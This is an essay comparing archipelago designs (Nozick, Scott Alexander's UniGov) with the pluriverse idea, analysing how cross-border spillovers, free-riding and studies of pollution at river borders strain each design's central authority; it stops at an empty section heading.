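# Shared commons and cross-border harms in archipelago and pluriverse designs for the future

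## Two designs for many ways of life on one planet

The archipelago model and the pluriverse are two families of proposals for a future that preserves many ways of life. In the archipelago model, people sort themselves into self-governing communities under a minimal common order, and each community lives more or less as it likes. Robert Nozick gave the model its philosophical form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and the blogger Scott Alexander named it in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). The pluriverse is a world made up of many distinct but entangled worlds, none of which has the right to define reality for the rest. The idea grew out of the Zapatista rebellion in southern Mexico and the work of anthropologists who study Indigenous and Afrodescendant communities in Latin America.

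People with these different ideas all have to try them on the same planet. Greenhouse gases, ocean fish, infectious disease and online information cross any border people could draw, and so do the effects of the chips, data centres and models behind powerful AI.

### Nozick's model and its projection

The Harvard philosopher Nozick is best known for defending the minimal state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this as a state that does nothing beyond protecting rights of life, liberty, property and contract. In most of his book, Nozick argues for the minimal state from individual rights. In the last chapter he argues for it again from utopian thought, and a reader can follow that argument without accepting the rest of the book.

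Nozick argues that utopia ought to be the best world imaginable for each person in it, yet the world you would choose for yourself is unlikely to be the one your neighbour would choose. So he asks you to imagine a world and live in it. You may fill it with anyone, living or invented, as long as every rational inhabitant has the same power as you and may either stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants have that power too. People leave to create new worlds, and some inhabitants of those worlds leave in turn. Nozick calls a world that everybody may leave in this way an association, and a world that holds some of its people back an "east-berlin". He then asks which associations would last.

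A stable association cannot include a tyrant, because everyone else would leave for a copy of the same world without him, where they would be better off. The same reasoning rules out any exploiting minority. In general, an association is stable only if no smaller group of its members would all be better off in an association of their own. Nozick compares this condition to the core in game theory, which is the set of divisions of goods that no coalition can improve on by breaking away with what it has.

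He also works out what each member receives. No association will admit a newcomer who would leave its existing members worse off. But associations compete for a newcomer who would benefit them, and since one can imagine any number of rival worlds, the offers rise until they match what the newcomer's presence is worth to the others. Members are thus rewarded much like workers in a competitive labour market, who each earn their marginal contribution. A group that unanimously prefers some other rule, such as equal shares, may live by it, and a dissenter moves to a world of people who agree with him.

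Nozick calls this reasoning intuitive and adds restrictions as problems arise. For example, the model would otherwise let you imagine people who want above all to be your slaves, so he forbids you to design people who you know will prefer your world to all others. He also does not show that any stable association must exist. Suppose a community of n people produces n² units of well-being and shares them equally. Each member then gets n units, so everyone always gains by moving to a larger community and no community is stable.

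On Earth, all this corresponds to a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them, leave when they wish, and reshape together. Nozick calls the common order around them the framework. Within it, a kibbutz, a yoga ashram and a strictly capitalist town may each try to realise its vision, so long as it doesn't force that vision on the others. Communities in this libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. They may restrict books, police sexual behaviour or share incomes equally, and a small communist community may require residents to share their income or leave.

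Nozick's simplest argument for the framework is that people differ too much for one kind of life to suit them all. He gives a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asks the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them. In a more interesting argument, he supposes that one best society does exist. He argues that we could no more find it just by thinking than a group of cavemen could have. He thinks a better method is a "filter device", in which many communities try out many patterns, people abandon or change the ones they dislike, and the remaining patterns improve.

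How much of this holds once the worlds are real places? Nozick lists four differences between the model and the world we live in.

- Nobody can create the companions they would like, and there may be too few people who share a given vision to make a community of it.
- Real communities "impinge upon one another". They need foreign relations, self-defence and some way of settling disputes. In the model, an association affects another only by drawing away some of its members.
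- It costs something to find out what other communities are like, and something more to move there.
- Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay, and then somebody has to protect the freedom to leave.

Impingement does the most damage to the filter, because the filter works by people leaving. A community that treats its own members badly loses them, but one that prospers by sending its smoke or sewage next door may lose nobody and pass easily, because the people it harms live elsewhere. Moving doesn't reliably help them either. In the model, people who leave a world escape all its effects, but a family that moves away from a coal-burning town still lives with the warming the town causes.

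Nozick does not claim that the model's virtues carry over automatically. If we cannot meet all of its conditions, he writes, it isn't obvious that we should meet as many as we can, since coming close may turn out worse than falling far short. He thinks he has made a case for the framework but has not established it. He equates the framework with the minimal state and gives it a central authority to stop invasions and judge disputes between communities.

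### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander came to a similar design from a puzzle about liberalism. A state that may stop only violence and theft cannot act against a cigarette billboard that leads more people to smoke, but if it may also stop indirect harms to the social fabric, every faction can find a reason to ban what it dislikes. In the story he tells to resolve this, a wizard reveals an archipelago that geographers had missed and gives a free galleon to any like-minded group large enough to found a colony. Religious conservatives, social-justice activists, devotees of pure capitalism and people who want to lose weight each sail off and write a charter. A united government, UniGov, keeps the peace among them, stops the carbon emissions of some islands from endangering others and guarantees that everyone can leave. This design is a form of partition, which divides people and territory so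 that each community bears the effects of its own choices. Alexander acknowledges the likeness to Nozick's utopia. He also doubts that anyone could build the Archipelago, because there is no empty frontier left and Americans who dislike their government's policies hardly ever move to Canada, or even to another state. Property, friends, family and jobs keep them in place. He treats the Archipelago as a pure case to measure real societies against, and hopes that online subcultures will bring them a little closer to it.

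### The pluriverse

The Zapatista Army of National Liberation, a largely Indigenous force from the mountains of south-eastern Mexico, rose against the Mexican government on 1 January 1994. Exactly two years later its command issued the *Fourth Declaration of the Lacandon Jungle* (1996), which Subcomandante Marcos signed. Near the end, it contrasts the world of the powerful, which has room only for themselves and their servants, with the one the rebels want: "In the world we want many worlds to fit." The phrase now circulates as *un mundo donde quepan muchos mundos*, a world where many worlds fit.

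In the rest of the declaration, the Zapatistas called on workers, students, squatters, artists and religious people across Mexico to help build a new nation in which all communities and languages would fit, rather than asking for a separate territory of their own. They founded a civic front whose members would neither hold nor seek public office, and they announced an intercontinental meeting. A Zapatista text in *We Are Everywhere* describes how rebels from five continents came to the village of La Realidad to find themselves "in others' worlds", which implies that these worlds were meant to be open to visitors.

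In *Commons in the Pluriverse*, the Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar explains what a "world" is with a scene from the Yurumanguí, a river in Colombia's Pacific rainforest. A father and his six-year-old daughter paddle a dugout canoe upstream on the rising tide. An outsider sees a parent teaching a child to steer. Escobar also sees the mangrove tree that became the canoe, the knowledge the father got from his elders, the tides and the moon, and the spirits that local people place in the worlds above and below this one. The community's world is made up of all these relations, which people and other beings maintain through daily practice. He calls such an outlook a relational ontology, an account of reality in which nothing exists before its relations to other things.

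Escobar contrasts it with the One-World World, John Law's term for a civilisation of private property, markets and a single notion of the real that claims to be the only world there is. Further south, around the port of Tumaco, there were no oil palm plantations in the 1970s, but by the mid-1990s they covered more than 30,000 hectares. They replaced forest and displaced communities. Escobar sees this as more than a loss of land. He argues that planters could do this only after turning a web of relations into "resources", and that the plantations leave no place for the world that was there before.

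He defines the pluriverse as a multiplicity of "mutually entangled and co-constituting but distinct worlds". He traces the notion to scholarly criticism of dualisms such as nature against culture, and to the survival of peoples who never lived by those dualisms. For the second source he mentions Ubuntu in parts of Africa, the Pachamama of South American Indigenous peoples, and Buddhist philosophy of mind. Mangrove communities, he writes, inevitably keep partial connections with the One-World World they oppose, and they struggle for a more equal footing within those connections. A boundary alone has not been enough for the Yurumanguí communities. In 1999 they won collective title to about 52,000 hectares, 82 per cent of the river basin, but armed conflict, illegal crops and large development projects have kept them from controlling it.

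Marisol de la Cadena and Mario Blaser took the title of their book *A World of Many Worlds* (2018) from the Zapatista phrase and made the pluriverse its programme. They define the pluriverse as "heterogeneous worldings coming together as a political ecology of practices", where a worlding is the activity of making a world, and add that the parties must negotiate a difficult life together while remaining different. They distrust the "national common good" that a state invokes on everyone's behalf, because they think the state can have such a good only by destroying whatever it cannot recognise. Alliances can form without such a good, as when villagers and environmentalists defend the same place though it is not the same thing to both. De la Cadena and Blaser call the part that stays different the uncommons.

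Separate territories would defeat the purpose of the pluriverse, because its worlds overlap. Nozick imagines worlds that start apart and treats contact between them as a later complication of real life, whereas Escobar's worlds have always been connected. A shrimp company and a fishing community on the same estuary can live in different worlds with no boundary between them. Advocates of the pluriverse do not propose to found one. They describe worlds that already exist and want them to survive.

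Katsu Masaki, in *Do pluriversal arguments lead to a 'world of many worlds'?*, objects that these advocates keep the linear idea of progress they criticise in modernisers and merely reverse its direction, away from Western modernity. The objection has some force against Escobar, who mostly writes of the One-World World as something to resist. It also raises the question of whether the liberal, commercial way of life has a place among the many. A defender can answer that it does, provided its adherents stop claiming it is the only one. Nozick sets a similar limit. His framework accommodates people who want to live out a vision or persuade others of it, but excludes what he calls imperialistic utopianism, which would force everyone into one pattern. Someone still has to enforce this limit against neighbours who ignore it.

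### Four terms, and the question of authority

In economics, a spillover, or externality, is an effect of one party's actions on others who had no part in the decision, such as smoke from a garden fire reaching a neighbour's washing. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish, such as the light from a street lamp. A common-pool resource is also hard to keep people from using, but each person's use leaves less for the others, as with the hot water in a shared house.

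Free-riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose twenty households live on a dark lane, and a $200 lamp would be worth $30 to each of them. If they each pay $10, each comes out $20 ahead. A household that pays nothing comes out $30 ahead, provided the others still buy the lamp. If enough households reason this way, the lane stays dark, although all twenty want the lamp.

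A town council can settle the matter by taxing everyone on the lane. Self-governing communities have no council above them unless somebody creates an overarching authority, a body whose decisions bind all of them whether or not they consent to each one. Nozick and Alexander each included one in their designs and tried to limit its tasks. The pluriverse's advocates, who according to Masaki value autonomy and non-hierarchy, have more reason to reject one, but they share the same air and oceans as everyone else. Can either design work without such an authority, and if not, who would run it?

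## Why a border does not contain a spillover

Partition is meant to make each community bear the effects of its own choices. But when most of those effects occur outside its border, a community can govern itself well, by rules that all its members accept, and still do far too little about the harm it causes there. The size of the shortfall can be calculated with simple algebra.

### Twenty communities under one sky

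Suppose n equal communities share the same air, and each decides how much smoke to keep out of it. A community that supplies q units of protection pays cq²/2, where c is a constant. One further unit costs about cq, which rises with q because people take the easy measures first. Each unit is worth b to every community, whoever supplies it.

A community that looks only after its own members adds protection, q, until the marginal cost, cq, equals the benefit to them of another unit, b, so it supplies b/c. But each unit is also worth b to each of the other n − 1 communities. If they all decided together and counted everyone's benefit, each would add protection until cq = nb and supply nb/c. A community acting alone therefore supplies 1/n of the best amount, or a twentieth if there are twenty communities.

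When b and c are both 1, each of the twenty communities acting alone supplies one unit at a cost of 0.5 and enjoys all twenty units, for a net gain of 19.5. If they act together, each supplies 20 units at a cost of 200 and enjoys all 400, for a net gain of 200. All of them therefore have good reason to sign an agreement to supply 20 units each. But a community that breaks the agreement and goes back to one unit saves 199.5 in costs and loses only 19 in protection. Its net gain rises to 380.5, and each of its neighbours loses 19. A further unit is worth the same however many there already are, so the gain from cheating is the same whether or not the others cheat.

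The shortfall grows as people divide the decision more finely. Keep the twenty as towns, and put them under fewer governments, each of which counts the benefit to all of its own towns:

| Governments | Towns under each | Units each town supplies | Net gain per town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 87.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 19.5 |

Replacing one government with two already loses a quarter of the gain. An archipelago has many governments, so it would be near the bottom of the table for any good of this kind.

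The model assumes that communities care nothing for each other, which is too pessimistic. Some concern for neighbours helps, but supply still falls far short. If each of the twenty values a benefit to a neighbour at a tenth of the same benefit to itself, it supplies 2.9 units where 20 would be best.

### The price of a common rule

The argument that one government for everyone always does best leaves out that people want different things. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the American economist Wallace Oates weighed spillovers against these differences. He assumed that a central government sets one level of a public service for everybody, while each local government suits its own residents. If nothing spills over and the centre has no cost advantage, local governments do at least as well, a result economists call the decentralisation theorem. If there are spillovers, the answer depends on how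 large they are.

Suppose two communities, Easton and Weston, value protection at 2 and 4 per unit, and supplying q units costs q²/2 in either one. A fraction k of each unit's value reaches the neighbour, so a unit supplied in Easton is worth 2 there and 4k in Weston, while a unit supplied in Weston is worth 4 there and 2k in Easton. The best amounts for the two communities together are therefore 2 + 4k in Easton and 4 + 2k in Weston. With these costs, supplying d units too many or too few in either community wastes d²/2.

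Under separate rules, Easton supplies 2 and Weston 4. These amounts are 4k and 2k below the best for each, and together they waste 10k². The best common rule is halfway between the two best amounts, at 3 + 3k. Easton then supplies 1 − k too much and Weston 1 − k too little, which wastes (1 − k)². With no spillover (k = 0), separate rules waste nothing and the common rule wastes 1. When half of the value crosses the border (k = 0.5), separate rules waste 2.5 and the common rule wastes 0.25. The common rule wastes less once k exceeds about 0.24, when roughly a quarter of the benefit reaches the neighbour.

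The more Easton and Weston disagree, the higher the k that the common rule needs. If they valued protection at 1 and 5, k would have to be above 0.36. Even if Easton placed no value on protection and Weston valued it at 6, the required k would rise only to about 0.41. Differences in what people want are a good reason for separate rules, but not a sufficient one for something that spreads as freely as a greenhouse gas.

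A rule that raises the total can still leave someone worse off. When k is 0.25, the common rule raises the two communities' combined net gain only slightly, from 14 to 14.06. Weston's share rises from 10 to about 11.7, while Easton's falls from 4 to about 2.3. Easton would vote against the rule, or move away if it could take its air with it. Weston could pay Easton enough to accept the rule, but would have only about 0.06 of its extra gain left.

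Oates's argument depends heavily on the assumption that a central government sets one level for everybody. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, drop that assumption because central governments build different roads and airports in different districts. A well-meaning central authority that could ask 2 + 4k of Easton and 4 + 2k of Weston would waste nothing at any value of k, so any fault in central decisions must come from their politics. Besley and Coate consider a legislature of locally elected representatives who spend from a shared budget. In one version, a bare majority of districts votes itself the benefits and charges the rest part of the cost, and nobody knows beforehand which districts will be in the majority. In an archipelago of twenty communities under a central council, eleven might vote themselves clean air partly at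 the expense of the other nine. In the other version, the representatives look after each other's districts, but voters elect people who favor more public spending than they do themselves, because the rest of the country shares the cost.

Oates's solution, in principle, was to match each shared good with a government whose territory covers exactly the people the good reaches. A river and a smoky valley would need different borders, and the atmosphere would need a government for the whole planet. Polycentric governance is a related but looser idea, in which many centres of decision at different scales act under some shared rules.

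### When the smallest or the largest effort decides

So far every unit of protection has added to a common total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that some shared goods do not add up this way. He imagined a low, round island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the dike along its stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so protection is a weakest-link good, in which the smallest effort determines how safe everyone is. He also imagined several batteries firing at a single incoming missile. This defense is a best-shot good, because only the best shot counts. Cuts in greenhouse gases are close to a summation good, in which people benefit from the sum of all their efforts. Containing an outbreak is closer to a weakest-link good, and discovering a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good.

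Equal communities have little reason to free-ride on dikes when the lowest one sets everyone's protection. If twenty communities each have b and c of 1, the best height for all is 1. If the others have built to 1, each does best to match them, because a lower dike would reduce its own protection as well as theirs. Cooperation can still fail for lack of trust, since a community that expects a neighbour to stop at 0.5 has no reason to build higher.

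The problem gets worse if one community values protection less or can afford less. Suppose nineteen communities value protection at 1 and the last values it at 0.1. The last community builds its dike to 0.1, which limits everyone's protection to 0.1. The nineteen could pay it to build to 0.955, the best height for the group. Each would need to contribute only about 0.02 and would gain about 0.40 from the higher dikes. Helping the weakest community is therefore in their own interest, but the fund that pays for the help is a summation good, and each of the nineteen would rather leave it to the others.

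With a best-shot good, one community's work serves everyone, so the others don't need to do it too. Twenty units would again be best for the group, but a community acting alone supplies only one, because supplying all twenty would cost it 200 and bring it 20. To reach twenty, the others have to share the cost, and each has a motive to wait for someone else to begin.

Having many communities helps with some of these goods and hurts with others. If each of twenty dikes independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all twenty hold. If each of twenty laboratories independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a cure, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one finds it. Nozick's filter benefits from more communities in the same way that the search for a cure benefits from more laboratories, but when communities share a danger, each additional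 one makes a failure more likely, as with the dikes.

### Lawsuits and bargains in place of a ruler

Nozick's brief discussion of pollution in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* partly answers the question of whether communities could deal with spillovers by suing and bargaining, without anyone to set a rule for all of them. He wants a society to permit a polluting activity when its benefits exceed its costs, including the harm from the pollution. His test is whether the people who benefit would be willing to pay enough to compensate the people harmed. For example, if passengers on a noisy airline service gain more than the airport's neighbours lose, the flights should continue, and the airline should actually pay, perhaps by soundproofing the houses and then compensating the owners for any remaining loss in value. He considers leaving the cost with the homeowners or spreading it over the whole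 society, but finds it fairest to charge those who benefit.

Nozick thinks ordinary lawsuits will do where each victim suffers a great deal, but small harms are harder to deal with. Somebody who imposes a twenty-cent cost on every person in the United States does tens of millions of dollars' worth of damage, yet none of the victims would gain by suing. If many people do the same, each victim may lose a good deal even though no single culprit is worth taking to court. Nozick blames high transaction costs, the time and money it takes to enforce a right, rather than private property itself. He suggests letting any lawyer sue on behalf of the public, on condition that the lawyer pays a share of the winnings to each person who claims it. The lawyers would keep the money that nobody claims, and firms might act as the public's agents for a yearly fee. He offers this only to make it plausible that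 some such arrangement is possible.

Such suits could repair the model of the twenty communities. If a court charged each community 19 for every unit of protection it failed to supply, 1 for each neighbour, a unit would be worth 20 to the community that supplied it, and each would supply 20 units. But the judges would have to know that 1 is the right figure, and they would need power over all twenty communities. In a footnote, Nozick praises J. H. Dales's rival scheme of selling transferable rights to pollute, but adds that it "unfortunately involves central decision" about the total amount. A court that sets damages for everybody also makes a central decision, because it sets the price of pollution, though it leaves the polluters to work out the amount. Nozick can accept this because his framework already has a central authority, but communities with no common court cannot sue each other.

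Nozick also considers only damage to people's property, such as their houses, clothes and lungs. He admits that nothing in his account prevents someone from sending all their smoke high above everyone's land and turning the sky "a murky grey-green". Much cross-border harm travels through air and water that nobody owns. Creating owners, as a libertarian may want to do, is a fair answer for a forest, and Nozick notes that the clearest cases of waste come from places without clear property rights, such as public forests that timber companies stripped bare. But a single owner of the atmosphere would in effect be a world government, and if many people each owned a slice of it, they would be back in the position of the twenty communities.

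The remaining option is bargaining. Easton and Weston should manage it, since both know that either can block the deal by refusing. With twenty parties, refusing is safer. Nozick explains why a few pages later, when he asks how people without a state could limit a danger that comes only from the sum of their separate acts. If the others agree to hold back, each person gains by staying out, because the others will probably stop some way short of the danger line, "leaving him room to squeeze in". He draws the same conclusion about any contract that needs nearly everyone to sign, because it will serve its purpose whether or not one particular person does.

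Philosophers disagree about whether people who restrain themselves may force others to do the same. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart suggested that people who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme owe the others a similar restraint, and John Rawls took up the idea as the principle of fairness. Robert Nozick rejects it. He imagines that 364 of your neighbours find a public address system, start broadcasting music, news and funny stories, and assign each person one day to run it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the broadcasts. When your turn comes after 138 days, he thinks you are free to refuse, since you never asked for the broadcasts and may prefer a day off to a whole year of them.

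On this view, an archipelago's framework may stop a community from sending smoke over the border, or make it pay for doing so, but may not make it contribute to a dike or a vaccine from which it will benefit. The model does not distinguish between harming neighbours and failing to help them, since a community that burns coal leaves them as badly off as one that fails to pay for a filter. Somebody has to decide whether people have a claim to clean air before anyone can say that the coal-burner is harming them rather than declining to help.

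Nozick requires those who ban a risky activity for their own safety to compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage compared with normal life, such as an epileptic who may not drive. A manufacturer who loses only his most profitable method gets nothing. He might be owed something if the forbidden method were the only way he could earn a living. Nozick calls that supposition extravagant, but it is more plausible for a town that has grown up around a coal mine.

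All of this assumes that money can measure the harm, as house prices do in the airport case. A community like those Escobar describes on the Yurumanguí river may not regard any sum as enough to compensate it. The compensation test then has no answer unless an outsider sets the price.

### What happens to rivers at borders

These arguments all assume that communities neglect harm outside their borders. Rivers are a good place to test this assumption, because water flows one way and scientists can measure what is in it on either side of a border.

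Sigman's *International Spillovers And Water Quality In Rivers* (2001; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2002) compares pollution in international rivers with pollution in rivers within one country, using data from the United Nations' river-monitoring stations. She concluded that free-riding may substantially increase pollution in international rivers. Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*, put her estimate at 40 per cent more pollution where rivers leave a country. But her estimates were sensitive to whether she allowed for fixed differences between countries. Land near a border may also differ from land elsewhere in its terrain, population or industry, and because national borders rarely move, she could not compare the same stretch of river with and without a border.

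Brazil's county borders change when districts break away to form new counties, which requires a referendum and a state law. The number of counties grew from 4,492 in 1991 to 5,807 in 2005. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, treated these changes as something close to an experiment. They collected 5,989 paired water readings taken between 1990 and 2007 at 372 pairs of upstream and downstream stations, covering all eight of the country's major river basins. The stations stayed in place, and 191 of the pairs had at least one border change. Their measure of pollution was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen used up as the organic matter in a litre of water breaks down, which is high where there is sewage.

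Brazilian counties have a good deal of influence over sewage because they zone land, build sewers, fine polluters and decide whether to tolerate riverbank settlements without sanitation. Lipscomb and Mobarak model a county government that considers only the harm to its own residents. Sewage released near the point where the river leaves the county flows past fewer of them, so the government allows more of it there. They therefore predict that pollution will rise at an increasing rate towards the exit border, then start to fall once the river enters the next county, whose own residents live downstream.

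Pollution rose by about 2 per cent for every kilometre a river came closer to the border where it left a jurisdiction, and the rise was steeper near the border. Pollution also fell after the river crossed the border, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Each additional border between two monitoring stations raised pollution by about 3 per cent.

Counties may split in places where towns are growing and the water is getting worse anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak allowed for population, income and a separate trend on each stretch of river. When they also controlled for the decision to split, by comparing splits that changed the borders a lot with splits that changed them little, the effect of an extra border grew to around 5 per cent. When they tested false dates some years before the actual splits, the pattern near the borders disappeared. They also found no consistent pattern for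 pollution from soil erosion, which a mayor can hardly shift towards one end of the county. In satellite images, night-time lights grew faster along the stretches that had become the downstream end of a county, which fits local water managers' accounts of informal settlements, but the difference was tiny.

Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate that a typical county split, which adds one border and moves the point where the river leaves the county from six kilometres downstream of a monitoring station to three, raises pollution by about 9 per cent. This brings the water at an average station close to unfit for recreation. The estimate of total damage is less certain than the pattern at the border, partly because splitting also brought counties larger budgets. *Decentralization and Water Quality* (Lipscomb and Mobarak 2007), an early draft with less data, also found extra pollution near borders but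 no overall worsening.

Sigman found in 2005 that when American states took over water regulation from the federal government, water quality downstream of those states fell by 4 per cent, at a cost that Lipscomb and Mobarak report as $17 million a year. Hatfield and Kosec's *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers* finds dirtier air in American metropolitan areas with more local governments. Because cities may differ in many other ways, it uses only the differences in the number of governments that come from natural topography. EPIC's *the environmental and economic consequences of internalizing border spillovers*, a notice for a talk at a University of Chicago energy institute, describes the reverse of Brazil's experiment, a study of more than 3,000 township mergers in China between 2002 and 2008. When a merger left a polluting firm in the middle of a township instead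 of at its edge, the firm's subsidies fell, its effective tax rate rose, and land prices near the old border went up.

Sigman (2007), in *Decentralization and Environmental Quality*, found that pollution varies more from place to place in federal countries. This favours local control, since Oates would expect such variation if local governments set policy to suit local tastes, but the variation alone cannot show whether people in the dirtier places chose the pollution.

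Several of these studies also examine what reduces the damage. Pollution at China's provincial borders fell after the central government gave local officials new incentives in 2006 to keep rivers clean, according to the American Economic Association's summary of work by Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao. That remedy came from a government with power over every province. Agreements between countries may also help. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) found that countries build more dams in areas some distance upstream of a foreign country, and found some evidence that water treaties and multinational financing restrain them.

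Volunteers can also work across a border. Grant and Langpap compared American monitoring sites within fifty miles upstream of a state border with sites further inland. Water quality was 3.5 per cent worse near the border, and by their measure oversight of polluting firms was 38 per cent worse. Local environmental groups, which often work across a whole watershed regardless of state lines, closed between 6 and 40 per cent of the gap, depending on the outcome. These groups lobby, sample water and plant trees along the banks. They also sue polluters under the federal Clean Water Act, which they could not do among communities that shared no law.

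The closest thing to a test of bargaining comes from Brazil, which in recent decades has set up river basin committees where counties negotiate with water users and civic groups. Lipscomb and Mobarak found that pollution rose by the usual 2 per cent or so per kilometre towards the border where no committee operated, but by only about 0.3 per cent where one did, which they could not distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that negotiation works, because only 339 of their readings came from places with a committee, and the difference between the two groups was smaller than its standard error. They call the result suggestive. The committees also include state and federal representatives, so the counties bargain in the presence of higher authorities.

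## The archipelago's central authority

When Brazil's counties bargained over their rivers, state and federal officials sat on the same committees. Nozick and Alexander also put a central authority above their communities, although both wanted a design that leaves people alone. Nozick's authority mainly stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Alexander first has UniGov ban war, then keeps adding to its duties.

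### Nozick's three tasks

An invasion is fairly easy to recognise. Nozick says only that the authority will settle disputes "in some reasonable fashion", and he gives most of his attention to the right to leave. It is unclear whether a woman may leave if her community paid for her medical training and she promised to practise there in return, whether a man may leave a family that depends on him or escape a punishment his community has imposed, and what either of them may take along. Children are a harder case. Nozick thinks somebody must make sure they learn what other ways of life exist, but their parents may not want them to hear of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom.

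He raises these cases to show how much remains to be worked out, and says that the principles will be complicated. The cases also widen the authority's powers. To enforce the right to leave, it has to rule on training contracts, family duties, property and extradition, and it needs some access to schools. A ruling for either side could ruin the scheme. If people who leave must repay the whole cost of their upbringing, hardly anyone can afford to go, and if they owe nothing, few communities will pay to train doctors.

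Nozick asks how people would select the authority and make sure that it does its job and nothing else, but he leaves both questions open. He writes that he has "nothing special to add" to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances, and in an endnote he quotes a scholar who sees no really satisfactory theoretical solution. He expects politics to continue because he doubts that any set of principles could be clear and complete enough to settle every case. He also suggests that different parts of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other. That would work well for rules about leaving a community, but two regions with different limits on greenhouse gases would still share one climate, so neither could see what its own limit had achieved.

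### The growing duties of UniGov

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the wizard first forbids the communities from making war. He could strike down aggressors himself, but he thinks it would be more natural for the communities to form a united government. Each community contributes to a military whose only job is to defeat anyone who invades a neighbour.

UniGov's second duty is to deal with externalities. If some communities emit so much carbon that global warming threatens to destroy others, UniGov makes them stop, and can send the military if they refuse. This is harder than repelling an invasion, which is easy to see and ends when the invaders leave. To limit carbon, officials have to measure each island's emissions, decide how much is too much, and keep checking for as long as people burn fuel.

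The third duty is to protect communities from unwanted media and technology, so nobody may broadcast to an island that doesn't want to listen. Alexander calls the fourth, the care of children, the most important. He imagines a colony of conservative Christians in which a daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to an island that suits her. If anyone holds her back or threatens her family, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Because younger children may not know they can ask to leave, UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities. Anyone who leaves can at least go to UniGov's capital, which has to admit everyone.

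UniGov's last role is taxation. Some parents might move to an island with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave once their children grow up. UniGov asks such people to pay extra tax in their new home, either to the island they left or to UniGov. Alexander suggests the second option so that a lesbian separatist, for example, does not have to subsidise the Christians who oppressed her. In a later passage he adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones, under a "strong central government" that stops any community from hurting another.

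He nevertheless writes that UniGov does "very very little" and calls it the perfect night-watchman state, or minimal state. By this point it has an army, embassies, a climate policy, teachers on every island and several kinds of tax. Its duties grow because dividing people among islands leaves some problems unsolved, and each new duty is a sensible response to one of them rather than an attempt to gain power.

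### Who decides what counts as harm?

Alexander designed the Archipelago to end quarrels over indirect harms, such as those caused by cigarette advertising. What he calls the Strict Principle of Harm lets a government act only against violence and theft, while the Loose Principle of Harm also lets it act against indirect harms.

Alexander thinks almost nobody accepts the strict version. Under the loose one, somebody can argue that the state must ban gay marriage because it will spread sexually transmitted diseases, and somebody else can argue that it must ban religious schools that preach against gay people because their pupils may grow up to commit hate crimes. Such arguments never end. Freedom of religion lets Catholics and Protestants live together without settling who is right, and the islands are supposed to do the same for culture. People who don't want free doughnuts at work can have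 an island without them and needn't convince anybody else.

UniGov has to apply the loose principle to carbon emissions between islands, although an island may follow the strict one at home. A coal fire on one island doesn't directly injure or rob anyone on another. Its carbon dioxide mixes with everyone else's, and years later the sea is slightly higher or a harvest slightly worse. The harm comes through a long and indirect chain of causes, more like the advertisement than a punch.

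Alexander's two sample quarrels can then recur between islands almost unchanged. People move freely among the islands and carry infections with them, so a strict island can complain that its neighbour's sexual customs endanger its own residents. A lesbian island can complain that the Christian schools next door are raising its future attackers. Both are now claims about harm across a border, which UniGov must either accept or dismiss. An island that dislikes its neighbour's way of life has a motive to describe its dislike as harm, because UniGov will not act on any other complaint. The stakes are higher than in an ordinary parliament because whoever wins the argument gets the help of the only army.

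In Alexander's archipelago, each island decides which media to refuse, so no central official has to establish whether a film really corrupts anyone. This rule fails for carbon dioxide because the islands share one atmosphere. Suppose a low-lying island wants a concentration of 350 parts per million, a second would accept 450, and a third, which lives off its coal, would accept 600. At least two of them will object to any concentration. If every island may refuse what crosses its border, the low-lying island sets the limit for all three. If none may refuse, the coal island can emit as much as it likes and the others have to live with the result.

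Measurement narrows this dispute, because scientists can establish how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet far more firmly than anyone can establish how films affect morals. But UniGov cannot determine by measurement how many flooded houses justify closing a mine. The Archipelago removes many disputes from central control, such as those over doughnuts, films and dress codes, but a wrong decision in the disputes UniGov must still settle affects everybody.

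### Harms that people cannot leave behind

In the Archipelago, leaving is supposed to protect the person who goes and put pressure on the community left behind. Alexander imagines factory owners who let their workers unionize because so many have already gone to the communally owned factory down the road. Neither effect works against a harm that reaches every island, because nobody can move out of its range and most of its victims never lived on the island where it began.

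Leaving can even make matters worse. Suppose a hundred people live on the coal island and forty want to close the mine, eleven short of a majority. If the forty move away, everyone who remains supports the mine, and it stays open.

Residents who think UniGov's carbon limit is too strict or too weak cannot escape it by moving to another island, because the same limit applies on all of them. They could leave the Archipelago for what Alexander calls the "barbaric outside world", but the atmosphere there is the same. Smoke from outside also reaches the islands, and UniGov has no authority over the people who produce it.

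### Who commands the army?

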